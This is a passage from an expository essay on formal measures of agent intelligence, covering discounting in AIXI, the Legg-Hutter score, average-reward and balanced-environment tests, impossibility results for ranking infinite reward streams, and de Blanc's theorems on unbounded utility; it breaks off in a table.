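A fixed γ is also an assumption about what the agent wants. In their work on the reward hypothesis, Bowling and colleagues derive it by adding a requirement they call temporal γ-indifference to the usual axioms of rational choice. In effect, putting the same step in front of two futures must multiply the difference between their values by γ, whatever happens in that step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and two futures are worth 1 and 0.2. If both begin one step later, the difference falls from 0.8 to 0.72, whether the agent spends the extra step asleep or fighting a fire.

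Legg and Hutter's framework relaxes this requirement because the goal system can assign different rewards to the same event based on the whole history. But the per-step bound limits how much this can compensate.

The earlier goal was to reach the South Pole once, on any date, for a single reward of 1. Suppose one route has a 50% chance of getting there in step 10 and otherwise fails, while another is certain to get there in step 100. Without discounting, the slower route is worth twice as much. With γ = 0.99, the extra 90 steps multiply the value of arriving by 0.40, so the agent prefers the faster route.

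To cancel the discount, the reward for arriving would have to grow by about 1% with every step of delay. A reward that started at 0.001 would reach the per-step bound of 1 after 687 steps and could grow no further. Discounting in the value function therefore cannot express indifference to when a goal is achieved, which the bounded total expresses easily. It does allow goals that the bounded total excludes, such as keeping a lamp lit forever, although later steps count for less.

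### Learning to act well

The choice of discount sequence also affects whether an agent can learn to act well at all. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider all deterministic computable environments and ask whether any single policy eventually does as well as possible in each of them. On their strong standard, the policy's value has to approach the best value available from its current situation. On their weak standard, this only has to happen on average over time, so the policy may keep making serious mistakes if they become rare enough. (An agent trapped in the hell of the Heaven and Hell environment passes both tests, since nothing it could do from there would be better.)

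"Asymptotically Optimal Agents" proves that no policy meets the strong standard of asymptotic optimality under any computable discount sequence. With geometric discounting, some policy meets the weak standard, but no computable policy does. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), no policy meets even the weak standard.

The reason is that longer horizons require more exploration. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives slightly less. In a second environment that looks the same at first, every "down" gives a reward of 1 once the agent has chosen "down" enough times in a row. The agent can tell the two environments apart only through a long run of "down", and the length of run it has to consider grows with its effective horizon.

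With geometric discounting, the horizon is constant, so the agent can explore less and less often. In Lattimore and Hutter's policy, the agent starts a burst of random actions at step k with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts for log k steps. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but the share of the agent's time they take up shrinks to zero. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the agent would repeatedly have to test "down" from some step t to step 2t, and it would lose too much reward in these tests for its average loss to shrink to zero.

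This result supports geometric discounting less than it seems to. A policy with a short horizon meets the standard more easily because the standard ignores rewards far beyond the horizon. The result also describes only the very long run. With natural logarithms, the bursts reach 69 steps, the half-weight horizon for γ = 0.99, at around step 10^30.

In simpler environments, a growing horizon can help. Hutter points to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines. With a fixed γ, even the best policy can keep playing an inferior machine forever, whereas quadratically shrinking weights lead to policies that eventually perform optimally.

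For example, suppose machine A always pays 0.5. Machine B either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent gives a 3% chance to its paying 1. Trying B once would reveal which. With γ = 0.95, the current step carries 5% of the remaining weight. The expected loss from trying B is 0.97 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.024, and the expected gain is 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015, so the agent stays with A. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the agent never learns what B pays. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the current step's share of the remaining weight shrinks over time, and the best policy tries B at step 63.

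AIXI does not explore in regular bursts. Lattimore and Hutter report an earlier proof by Orseau that AIXI fails the weak standard, because in some environments it eventually stops exploring. They expect that adding an exploration component like theirs would fix this, but do not prove it.

### Where later definitions put the bound

Later definitions of AIXI put the discount in the value function. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, assume rewards between 0 and 1, finite sets of actions and perceptions, and a discount sequence with a finite sum. They do not limit the total reward an environment can give. Their definition covers Hutter's original finite lifetime as a special case.

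Leike and Hutter also find that an infinite future makes AIXI harder to approximate. With a finite lifetime, an algorithm that keeps revising its answer can eventually settle on actions arbitrarily close to the best. This is impossible under AIXI's traditional formula with discounting over an infinite future, because the formula calculates values on the condition that the interaction never ends. Leike and Hutter restore the guarantee by calculating the value one step at a time.

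*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hutter and Legg, gives a recent informal account of the theory. It lists three core assumptions behind AIXI: the environment is computable, simpler environments are more probable in advance, and somebody has specified a time horizon or a discounting scheme. The list does not include a limit on the environment's total reward.

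Genewein and colleagues describe Υ, which they call the Legg-Hutter score, as the expected cumulative reward over all computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones, and say that no agent can score higher than AIXI. This requires the score to use the same horizon or discounting scheme as the agent. Otherwise almost every agent would have an infinite score. A shared scheme would also remove the mismatch that Legg noted between AIXI and Υ, but it would bring back the free parameter that the bounded total was meant to avoid. Genewein and colleagues accept this, writing that when a task has no end, there is no unique best way to weigh near rewards against distant ones.

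## What a bounded total does to the scoring of learning, and average reward as an alternative

Legg and Hutter bounded the total to avoid choosing a single γ. In Legg's view, the reward-summable environments together represent "every possible temporal preference". Legg and Veness refer slightly more narrowly to all computable distributions of rewards.

Υ has a time preference of its own, because it gives each of these preferences a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a weighted sum of time preferences is itself a time preference.

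### The discount hidden in the weights

*On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (Hernández-Orallo, 2010) points out that any environment can easily be made to respect the bound by dividing the raw reward of step k by 2^k, but this only builds a discount sequence into the environment. If a universal machine then generates the environments, the result is basically the same as dropping the bound and drawing an external discount sequence from a universal distribution.

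He does not give a calculation. The following sketch is not his, but it supports him and uses only Legg's definitions.

Take a world ν whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 in every step, and a computable discount sequence d whose weights sum to at most 1. Together they make a reward-summable environment that pays dₖrₖ in step k. Its shortest program typically needs about K(ν) + K(d) bits, so its weight in Υ is about 2^(−K(ν)) · 2^(−K(d)). For a policy that acts the same way in every version, adding up the scores over all sequences d gives roughly

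2^(−K(ν)) · E(D₁r₁ + D₂r₂ + D₃r₃ + …), where Dₖ = Σ_d 2^(−K(d)) · dₖ

D is a simplicity-weighted sum of all the discount sequences. The weights 2^(−K(d)) add up to at most 1, so D has a finite sum too. Υ therefore scores all these versions of ν together as if it applied the single discount sequence D.

Suppose D combined only two sequences, 2^(−k) with a complexity of 5 bits and 1/(k(k+1)) with 7 bits. The first has four times the weight of the second. Both equal 1/2 at step 1, so the first supplies 80% of D₁. The second shrinks more slowly, so it supplies 70% of Dₖ by step 10 and practically all of it by step 100. In general, a sequence that shrinks more slowly eventually dominates, however small its weight.

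With all computable sequences included, D matches Hutter's weights 2^(−K(k)) up to a constant factor. Dₖ is at least a constant times 2^(−K(k)) because a sequence that puts all its weight on step k takes about K(k) bits to describe. The matching upper bound follows from a standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. For most steps D falls slightly faster than 1/k, with the same spikes at easily described steps.

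So Legg's claim holds for computable discount sequences with a finite sum. Each of them has a place in the measure, but the measure also fixes how much each one counts. (D doesn't cover everything in Υ, since some environments don't split into a world and a discount sequence. One might pay 1 the first time the agent solves a puzzle, whenever that happens.)

The sequence 1/(k ln² k), starting from step 2, is a smooth stand-in for D. The first 1,000 steps carry 93% of its weight, but 3.4% lies beyond step one million. Under these weights, Legg's agent that earns 0.1 for 90 steps and then 1 forever has a value of about 0.2, well below the 0.5 of the agent that never explores.

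A different reference machine could reverse that ranking. The match with 2^(−K(k)) holds only up to a constant factor, and a machine on which sequences with late rewards have very short programs would give the explorer the higher value. Legg and Hutter removed γ as a separate parameter, but the time preference over any finite stretch of steps now depends on the reference machine, which was already a parameter.

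Some later work openly accepts this kind of arrangement. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares agents by treating environments as voters, with an ultrafilter determining which sets of voters count as a majority. It says time discounting involves many arbitrary decisions with no known intrinsic relation to intelligence, and leaves them all to the choice of ultrafilter. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still follows Legg and Hutter in leaving discounting to the environments, and calls the choice of reference machine highly nontrivial.

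### Ten steps of learning

Hernández-Orallo next objects that in the overwhelming majority of reward-bounded environments, the first actions are "astronomically more important than the rest", and an agent takes these actions while it is still exploring.

Legg's alternation game, which gives a reward of 2^(−k) if the agent changes its action in step k, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the game compares the first action with an imaginary earlier one, so that perfect play earns 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that earns nothing for ten steps and then plays perfectly forever gets 1/1,024, a loss of 99.9% of the total. An agent that tosses a coin in every step can expect 1/2, which is about 500 times as much.

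A fairer comparison is with an agent that acts at random for ten steps, then works out the rule and never makes another mistake. Its expected total is 0.5005, against 0.5 for the coin-tosser. Legg uses the game to show that an agent with a longer memory outranks one that can't relate its action to the previous one. The game ranks them correctly, but it barely rewards learning that takes ten steps.

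The shrinking factor of 2 partly causes this. If the game gave rewards of 1/(k(k+1)) instead, the same learner would expect 0.545. A designer could also include a practice period by giving 0.0001 for each alternation in the first 1,000 steps and 0.009 for each in the next 100. The total would still be at most 1, and a learner that wasted ten steps during practice would lose at most 0.001.

Υ also includes this version, but gives it less weight because its program has to specify the practice period. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) makes the general point that postponing much of the reward usually takes a longer description.

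No choice of weights removes the problem completely. An agent's rewards in a reward-summable environment have a finite sum, so if it earns anything, it earns 99% of its total within some finite number of steps. That could take millions of steps, but the infinitely many steps after them contribute only the remaining 1%.

### Is it fair to count mistakes made while learning?

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard objects that the measure adds up rewards from the first step, "with no time to learn", whereas people get time to learn before anyone judges their intelligence.

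His own measure separates the two. In each step, the environment produces a 0 or a 1 and the agent tries to predict it. The agent passes an environment if, from some step onwards, it is always right. Its intelligence is a pair of numbers (m, t), where m is the largest number such that it passes every environment with at most m internal states, and t is the step after which it makes no mistakes in any of them. An agent with m = 5 and t = 40 ranks above one with m = 5 and t = 400, but both rank below an agent with m = 6, even if that agent needs ten million steps.

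One reply to Hibbard is that early mistakes do real harm. A medical system that misdiagnoses its first hundred patients has harmed a hundred people, and later successes don't undo that. Legg and Hutter also regard learning quickly as part of intelligence, so they would not want a measure that ignored the learning period. And every agent has some unavoidable early losses, so these are less of a handicap in a comparison than they first appear.

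This is a good reason to count early mistakes, but not to count them as heavily as the alternation game does. A mistake in step 1 of that game loses a reward of 1/2, as much as missing every later reward. The first misdiagnosed patient does not matter as much as all later patients put together. Hibbard's measure gives early mistakes too little weight, because no reduction in learning time can make up for a difference of one in m.

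### Positive rewards and the clock

Hernández-Orallo has two further complaints about tests that run for a fixed time while agents act at their own speed. When rewards are never negative, even a random agent collects more the longer the test lasts. Such rewards also encourage an agent to act fast and rashly.

In one of his examples, a robot chooses among three buttons, and in each step one of them pays 0.1. A robot that always presses the same button, three times per second, is right half the time and collects 4.5 in 30 seconds. Another presses buttons at random ten times per second, is right a third of the time, and collects 10 in 30 seconds, or 20 in a minute. The second robot has the higher total even though it earns less per action.

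Bounding the total reward limits these gains but doesn't remove them. In the alternation game, a random agent's expected score is 0.25 after one step and 0.48 after five, so the score still depends on when the examiner stops the test.

Both complaints are stronger against a practical test than against Υ. The definition of Υ ignores how long an agent takes to act, and every interaction goes on forever. The rewards in the alternation game shrink with each step, however long the step takes, so an agent could think for an hour about its second action without losing anything. Acting quickly helps only if the test will be stopped, as any real test must be.

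### Average reward

The main alternative to a bounded total is average reward, which gives every step the same weight:

U = the limit, as m grows, of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m

The per-step bound keeps U between 0 and 1, and nobody has to choose a γ. In the two-button environment, always pressing A scores 1 and always pressing B scores 0.5. An agent that presses B for a million steps and then switches to A also scores 1. Average reward thus expresses the one preference that Legg's claim could not cover, that every step of an unending future counts equally.

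Average reward can't usefully score agents if total reward is bounded. If the total never exceeds 1, the average after m steps is at most 1/m, so it tends to 0 for every agent, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out. Scoring agents by average reward therefore requires allowing environments where total reward is unbounded.

Hutter proved in 2006 that average reward is closely related to discounting. His result covers any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, and any discount sequence that has a finite sum and never increases. Let Vₖ be the discounted value from step k onwards, scaled so that the remaining weights add up to 1. If the long-run average reward U exists and Vₖ converges as k grows, its limit is U.

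The theorem concerns an agent's distant future, so it doesn't make the two methods interchangeable. An agent that earns nothing for 90 steps and then a reward of 1 per step forever has a long-run average of 1, and its Vₖ is also 1 from step 91 on. But with γ = 0.95, its value at step 1 is only 0.01.

Either limit can also fail to exist. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average converges to 1/2, but with γ = 0.95 the discounted value alternates between 0.513 and 0.487 and has no limit. Hutter shows that whether the existence of one limit implies the existence of the other depends on how fast the effective horizon grows. If it grows at least in proportion to k, the discounted limit exists whenever the average limit does. If it grows at most in proportion to k, the average limit exists whenever the discounted limit does. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows exactly in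 proportion to k, so either both limits exist or neither does.

### When there is no average

One of Hutter's examples has no long-run average reward. The reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last.

| Steps so far | Total reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
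| 63 | 21 | 0.333 |

The average keeps swinging between one third and about two thirds, so it has no limit. An agent can easily produce this sequence in the environment where the reward equals the agent's action, 0 or 1. That environment has a short program, so a version of Υ based on average reward would have no score for this agent without some convention for such cases.

An obvious convention is to use the lowest value that the average keeps returning to, which here is 1/3. But then the weighted sum of an agent's scores no longer equals its score under the weighted mixture of environments, and that equality linked Υ to AIXI. Suppose a second environment pays 1 for action 0 and nothing for action 1. The same agent scores 1/3 there too, so its mean score over the two environments is 1/3. If a coin toss decides at the start which environment the agent faces, however, its expected reward is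 1/2 in every step, so its score under the mixture is 1/2.

### Any finite failure is free

The more serious problem with average reward is that no finite stretch of failure affects it. A diagnostic system that is wrong about its first billion patients and right about everyone after them has the same average as one that was right from the start. It can even keep making mistakes forever, if they become rare enough. If it fails only on patients 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its average is still 1.

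Legg notes a similar weakness in standards that require only eventual success. If the task is to find the action with the highest reward, an agent that tries every action in turn will meet such a standard, however slowly it learns.

Average reward also makes one-off achievements worthless. A single reward of 1 for reaching the South Pole adds only 1/m to the average after m steps, which tends to zero as m grows. The goal system could instead give a reward of 1 in every step after the agent arrives, but this runs into the problem with unlimited lifetimes that Hutter sums up as "Immortal agents are lazy". The average approaches 1 whether the agent arrives in step 100 or step one billion, so the agent has no reason to set out today.

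A finite test avoids this extreme. If every agent takes exactly 1,000 steps, the average is the total divided by 1,000, so early failures count as much as late ones. The total and the average then rank agents identically, and their rankings can differ only when agents take different numbers of steps.

### Balanced environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe base their test on such finite averages and also change the rewards. They call an environment balanced if every reward lies between −1 and 1 and an agent that acts at random has an expected total reward of 0.

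In their example, an agent faces three cells, each with a button. One cell holds a white ball, one holds a black ball, and one is empty. Pressing the white ball's button gives a reward of 1, the black ball's button gives −1, and the empty cell's button gives 0. At each step, the balls move into one of four equally likely arrangements. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, and the black ball is never there.

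| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always press button 1 | 0.5 |
| Always press button 2 | −0.25 |
| Always press button 3 | −0.25 |
| Press a random button | 0 |
| Look for the white ball and press its button | 1 |

A positive average now means the agent did better than chance, and a longer test doesn't help a random agent. Hasty actions are also no longer safe, because they can lose what the agent has already earned.

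The alternation game becomes balanced if it gives a reward of 1 for changing action and −1 for repeating one. After 100 steps, the agent that acts at random for ten steps and then plays perfectly has an expected average reward of 0.9, while the coin-tosser's is 0. With the bounded total, the two agents' scores differed by only 0.0005.

A designer can often balance a task by shifting all its rewards by a constant. In the Two Coins Game, a random guesser wins a third of the time, so paying 2/3 for a correct guess and −1/3 for a wrong one brings its expected reward to 0. This requires knowing how well a random agent would score, which is easy to work out for coins but very hard for a task like running a hospital. Balance is therefore more useful for building tests than for describing the universe an agent acts in.

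### The stopping trick and its repair

An agent that can choose when to act can exploit the plain average. Suppose the examiner divides the total reward by the number of actions taken, and a balanced environment gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the agent does. The agent can act at random, as fast as possible, until its average is positive, and then do nothing for the rest of the test.

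Half the time, the first reward is 1 and the agent stops with a perfect average. If the first reward is −1, the agent continues until its total reaches 1, which might take three actions and give an average of 1/3. A fast enough agent following this rule has an expected average of about 0.57, although it has learned nothing. Hernández-Orallo gives a figure of 0.58 for this kind of opportunistic stopping, and proves that in some balanced environments a random agent can get a positive expected average this way without knowing when the test will end.

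Dividing by elapsed time instead of by the number of actions would favor faster agents again. His fix keeps the average per action but ignores the most recent actions if the agent has been idle since. If the agent has taken n actions, the last at time t, and the test ends at time τ, only the first n · t/τ (rounded down) actions count.

Suppose an agent receives −1, 1, −1, 1 and 1 in the first second and then stops, with an average of 0.2. If the test ends after two seconds, only the first two actions count, and the average is 0. If it ends after five seconds, only the first action counts, and the average is −1. Under this rule, an agent can't gain by stopping as soon as its average turns positive. Its average was zero or negative at every earlier point, so removing even the last action leaves no positive score.

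Hernández-Orallo proves that with this repair, no random agent that eventually stops can keep a positive expected score in a balanced environment as the test time grows. Agents can still gain by pausing at the right moments. He accepts this as part of an agent's behaviour, and proves that no way of timing actions is best in every balanced environment. The repair also penalises an agent whose decision times increase rapidly, because a long pause for thought looks the same as stopping.

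He compares the scoring methods on twelve criteria of his own, such as whether random agents get a central value and whether the first actions count as much as later ones. The repaired average in balanced environments meets eleven, and the bounded total meets five. The bounded total meets two of its five, resistance to stopping and to other manipulations of timing, because an agent whose rewards are never negative can't raise its total by doing nothing.

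These results are about measuring agents, and Hernández-Orallo says discounted reward may still work well for designing them. The examiner also has to decide how long each finite test lasts. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reduce the importance of that choice by letting the time grow. Their test allows one microsecond in the first environment and increases the time by half for each new one, so the time per environment exceeds one second after 35 increases. This lets the test suit both fast programs and slow animals, but the examiner still chooses the length of the whole test, and a shorter test gives more weight to speed.

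## Totals without a bound: infinite sums and unbounded rewards

A critic who finds all these substitutes artificial may prefer to drop the bound on total reward. If the reward at each step is still bounded, the only problem is that the total can be infinite. If a single reward can also be of any size, even discounting no longer guarantees a finite total.

### Staying ahead

Economists have long studied the first case, with generations in place of steps and each generation's welfare in place of a reward. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, gives the example of a forest. If every generation cuts only what grows back, each gets 0.25. Alternatively, the first n generations hold back and get 0.1 each, the next n cut as much as they can and get 1 each, and every later generation gets nothing. With γ = 0.99 and n = 80, using up the forest has a discounted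 value of about 0.30, compared with 0.25 for preserving it. Raising γ doesn't prevent this, because a larger n brings the value of using up the forest back to about 0.30.

The undiscounted totals favour preservation. Using up the forest yields 88 in all, while the total from preserving it passes 88 after generation 352 and keeps growing. Under the overtaking criterion, which economists introduced in 1965, one stream of rewards is better than another if its running total is always higher from some step on. This criterion ranks the two buttons correctly. It also counts finite losses, which average reward ignores. An agent that presses button B for a million steps before switching to A stays 500,000 behind one that always presses A.

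Sometimes neither stream stays ahead. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives an agent a single choice between two streams:

u = 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

v = c, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

After an odd number of steps, u leads by 2 − c, and after an even number, v leads by c. With c = 0.5, the lead alternates forever between 1.5 for u and 0.5 for v, so the overtaking criterion ranks neither above the other. A variant called average overtaking uses the lead averaged over time. The average lead of u tends to 1 − c = 0.5, so this variant ranks u higher.

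Jonsson has a good argument for this variant in problems with finitely many states and actions. The argument applies to any criterion that meets five conditions, including that every improvement counts and that swapping two rewards makes no difference. If a policy is the best by such a criterion among those whose actions depend only on the current state, it is also the best of them by average overtaking.

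But environments in Υ can have infinitely many states, and in those the variant can fail too. One example compares Hutter's sequence, which alternates runs of ones and zeros of doubling length, with a constant reward of 0.5. After 7, 15, 31 and 63 steps, the sequence's total reward minus the constant's total is 1.5, −2.5, 5.5 and −10.5. The average of this difference over all steps so far is 0.43, −0.20, 0.81 and −1.00, so the average keeps changing sign too.

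Υ could use the overtaking criterion directly. After n steps no total exceeds n, so the weighted sum over all environments is finite, and one agent counts as more intelligent than another if its weighted sum is higher from some n on. This needs neither a bound on total reward nor a γ, but it ranks agents instead of scoring them, and it leaves some pairs unranked. There may also be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a single reward grows the longer the agent waits to claim it, so a later claim always overtakes an earlier one.

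### Why no score can be fair to every step

Someone who wants a score with no time preference would ask for at least two properties, which economists call strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Strong Pareto requires that if one stream is never lower than another and is higher in at least one step, it scores higher. Finite anonymity requires that swapping the rewards of two steps leaves the score unchanged.

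Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, considered streams whose values lie anywhere between 0 and 1. As Lauwers states the theorem, no complete ranking of these streams satisfies both requirements and is also continuous. Continuity means roughly that tiny changes to the rewards cannot abruptly reverse a ranking, where the size of a change is the largest difference in any one step. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, dropped continuity and proved that no real-valued score meets the two requirements.

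The proof, outlined here, needs only two possible rewards, 0 and 1. Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let S(r) be the stream that gives a reward of 1 in step n if qₙ is less than r, and 0 otherwise. Let S⁺(r) be the same stream with a single 0 changed to 1, so that S⁺(r) scores higher than S(r).

Take any s greater than r. S(s) gives a reward of 1 in infinitely many steps where S(r) gives 0. After at most one swap, S(s) is therefore at least as good as S⁺(r) in every step and better in some, so it scores higher. The scores of S(r) and S⁺(r) are thus the endpoints of an interval, and the intervals for different values of r do not overlap. Each interval contains a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

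*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extends the argument to the overtaking criterion. No real-valued score matches all of the criterion's rankings, even if the only rewards are 0 and 1.

The proof needs a stream for every real number, so it does not cover the case where programs describe the agents and environments. Programs can be put in a list, so the streams they produce can be listed too, as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Each stream can then be scored by adding up 2^(−n) over every n for which it is at least as good as xₙ in every step, after finitely many swaps if necessary. This score satisfies both requirements, but its size depends on the order of the list, so a difference of 0.1 between two streams has no meaning. AIXI and Υ multiply values by probabilities and add them up, which makes sense only if the sizes of the differences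 are meaningful.

Asking only for a complete ranking, rather than numbers, does not help much. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that rankings satisfying both requirements exist, but his proof uses the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without saying how to find them. Lauwers and William Zame later showed that no complete ranking of this kind has an explicit description. An explicit criterion must therefore drop at least one of these properties. Discounting drops indifference to order, average reward drops the principle that every improvement counts, and the overtaking criterion drops completeness.

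Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, weaken the demand for improvement so that a stream must score higher than another only if it is never lower and is strictly higher in all but finitely many steps. A score that meets this demand and ignores the order of rewards exists if and only if the set of possible rewards has no subset ordered like the integers, endless in both directions. Such a score therefore exists for any finite set of rewards, but not for the full interval from 0 to 1.

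Legg and Hutter's finite set of rewards would therefore qualify, but the score that Dubey and Laguzzi construct is little use for comparing agents. With rewards of 0 and 1, it ranks reward streams by their number of zeros, and all streams with infinitely many zeros tie. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, every guesser is practically certain to be wrong infinitely often, so a good guesser scores the same as a bad one.

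"No time preference" can mean that a stream keeps its rank under every rearrangement, or only under finitely many swaps. Under the stronger meaning, an agent that wins 99 steps in every 100 would tie with one that wins 1 in every 100. Both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so a rearrangement can turn either into the other. Only the weaker meaning is compatible with preferring the first agent.

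### Rewards of any size

Legg and Hutter's framework excludes unlimited single rewards. Suppose the critic wants them admitted too, and proposes discounting to keep the totals finite.

If γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is infinite in an environment that pays 2^k in step k. The discounted reward in step k is 0.9^k × 2^k = 1.8^k, which is 1.8 in step 1, about 357 in step 10 and about 3.4 × 10^25 in step 100. With γ = 0.4, the discounted rewards in this environment are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, and they add up to 4. But an environment that pays 3^k then has discounted rewards of 1.2^k, whose sum is infinite. For any computable discount sequence with positive weights γₖ, a short program can pay 1/γₖ in step k, so that every discounted reward is exactly 1 and the sum is again infinite.

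Excluding these environments may not be enough to make the average finite. Even if each environment gives a reward only in the first step, so that every total is finite, the average over all environments may not be.

de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this for a simple model. The agent chooses a number, the environment returns another number, and the utility depends on the number returned. The theorem has three assumptions:

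- Every computable environment that fits the agent's observations so far has a positive probability.
- Some program calculates a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities.
- The size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is always at least that of some computable function with no upper limit.

The expected utility of any choice the agent has not yet tried is then undefined. For a computable utility function, the expected utility converges if and only if the function is bounded.

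*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents like AIXI that interact with an environment step by step. Utility now depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. The third assumption becomes that a program can sometimes compute a lower bound on the utility from a finite beginning of the sequence, and that these lower bounds have no upper limit. Every policy then has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is always undefined.

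AIXI's weights satisfy the second assumption, although no program can compute the complexity K. The length of any known program for an environment is an upper limit on the environment's K, and so gives a lower limit on its weight.

### Short programs, enormous numbers

The proof works because short programs can print enormous numbers. Suppose a 100-bit program prints a tower of ten 10s, meaning 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on. An environment that gives a reward of this size has a weight of roughly 10^(−30), and multiplying such a large number by that weight makes almost no difference. Ten more bits reduce the weight to about a thousandth of its previous value, but they can make the tower hundreds of levels high.

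Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs prints before stopping. De Blanc compares the values of B to the Busy Beaver numbers, a sequence that grows too fast for any program to compute. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function stayed above B from some point on, some program j could use it to print a number larger than B(j), which contradicts the definition of B.

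Each program that prints a number can be converted into an environment that fits all observations so far and then delivers perceptions worth at least that number. The conversion is mechanical, so the lower bound on the environment's probability shrinks at a computable rate, but B grows faster than any computable function. Infinitely many environments therefore each contribute a term of at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum cannot converge.

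Learning doesn't rule out these environments, since they are consistent with everything the agent has seen. Comparing two actions doesn't remove the problem either. These environments give the same rewards whatever the agent does, but for each of them there is a slightly longer program that gives the reward only if the next action is A, and another that gives it only if the next action is B. The difference in expected reward between A and B then has infinitely many large positive and negative terms, so it is undefined.

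### The counterexamples

A commenter on LessWrong offered several counterexamples to the 2007 theorem. The first assigns outcome n a utility of n and puts all the probability on n = 1, so the expected utility is 1. This counterexample violates the theorem's first assumption, which requires a positive probability for every computable environment that fits the data, and the commenter withdrew it.

The second gives outcome n a probability of 2^(−n) and a utility of n when n is even and −n when n is odd. The sum converges to −2/9. Cancellation between positive and negative terms can't make the theorem's sum converge, although the commenter thought it could. The terms of a convergent series must shrink towards zero whatever their signs, and infinitely many of the theorem's terms have a size of at least 1.

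This example depends on probabilities that do not meet the theorem's assumptions. The outcome 10^100 has probability 2^(−10^100), although a very short program can print 10^100. Under the theorem's assumptions, an outcome's probability depends on how hard it is to describe, so some gigantic outcomes must be far more probable than they are in this example.

A third example keeps the same probabilities, but utility grows only as the logarithm of n, and only when n is a power of 2. It fails for the same reason. Under the theorem's assumptions, slow growth does not prevent the failure, because even the logarithm of B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

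The commenter also doubted that any probability distribution could satisfy the assumptions, because there are uncountably many environments. But only the computable ones need a positive probability, and those can be listed. The 2009 paper gives an example in which the nth program's weight is proportional to 2^(−n).

Another suggestion was that an agent could work with the range over which an undefined expected utility varies, which might be narrow, say from −1.1 to 1.1. But the range depends on the order in which the agent adds up the environments, and no order is correct.

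One proposed remedy for the result in the second paper is discounting. If rewards grow no faster than a known exponential rate, a small enough discount factor γ makes the sums converge. For example, with rewards of at most 2^k in step k and γ = 0.4, the discounted total never exceeds 4. The utility is then bounded, so the theorem does not apply to it, though none of the proposals refutes the theorem.

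### Ways around the theorem

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the result. The simplest is a bounded utility function, which Wyeth and Hutter's continuity requirement already guarantees.

Excluding enough of the environments with enormous payoffs would also work. But AIXI would then no longer cover every computable environment, and its designer would have to justify each exclusion, as Legg and Hutter had to justify theirs.

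The theorem does not cover utility functions that depend on the world instead of the agent's perceptions, though de Blanc thinks it may generalise to them. It seems likely to hold for many such goals, since a program that describes a world with an enormous number of lit lamps can be as short as one that only shows them to the agent.

The remaining option is an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity. This utility is unbounded, but if the agent's policy is computable, an environment with a short program cannot produce a very complex sequence, so high utilities have low probabilities. If the nth program has weight 2^(−n), the expected utility is finite.

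With AIXI's weights, the expected utility is infinite. There are about 2^b numbers with b binary digits, and describing one of them takes at most about b + 2 log₂ b bits, so their combined weight is at least roughly 1/b². Most of them have a complexity of around b. An environment that simply displays such a number, followed by zeros, has almost the same weight and complexity as the number itself. The numbers with b digits therefore add about b × 1/b² = 1/b to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. An agent with AIXI's weights would need a utility function that grows even more slowly.

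### Near the ceiling

The theorem is a strong argument for bounded utility, but bounds also have a drawback. Suppose an agent has reached 99.999% of its maximum utility and then discovers that the universe is far larger than it thought. It has at most 0.001% left to gain, so it would have little reason to live longer or spread a good future further. Critics on LessWrong found this mathematically ugly and possibly dangerous.

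One reply is that a small gain is still a gain. An agent that maximises expected utility will extend a good future whenever it can do so without giving up something it values more, and expanding may also protect what it already has. But it will not take serious risks. At 99.999% of the maximum utility, it would accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing everything, even in exchange for reaching the maximum. Some people would welcome that caution, as with the squashed totals earlier.

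A defender can also point out that the objection has to hold for every bounded function, including those that approach their bound very slowly. One example is the squashed total T/(S + T), where T is the number of units of success and S is a scale the designer chooses. The table shows what an agent with 100,000 units would do at four scales. In each gamble, losing leaves the agent with nothing.

| Scale S | Highest risk it would accept to double its units | Lowest chance of 10^30 units it would prefer to keeping what it has |
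|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200,000 | 99.999% |
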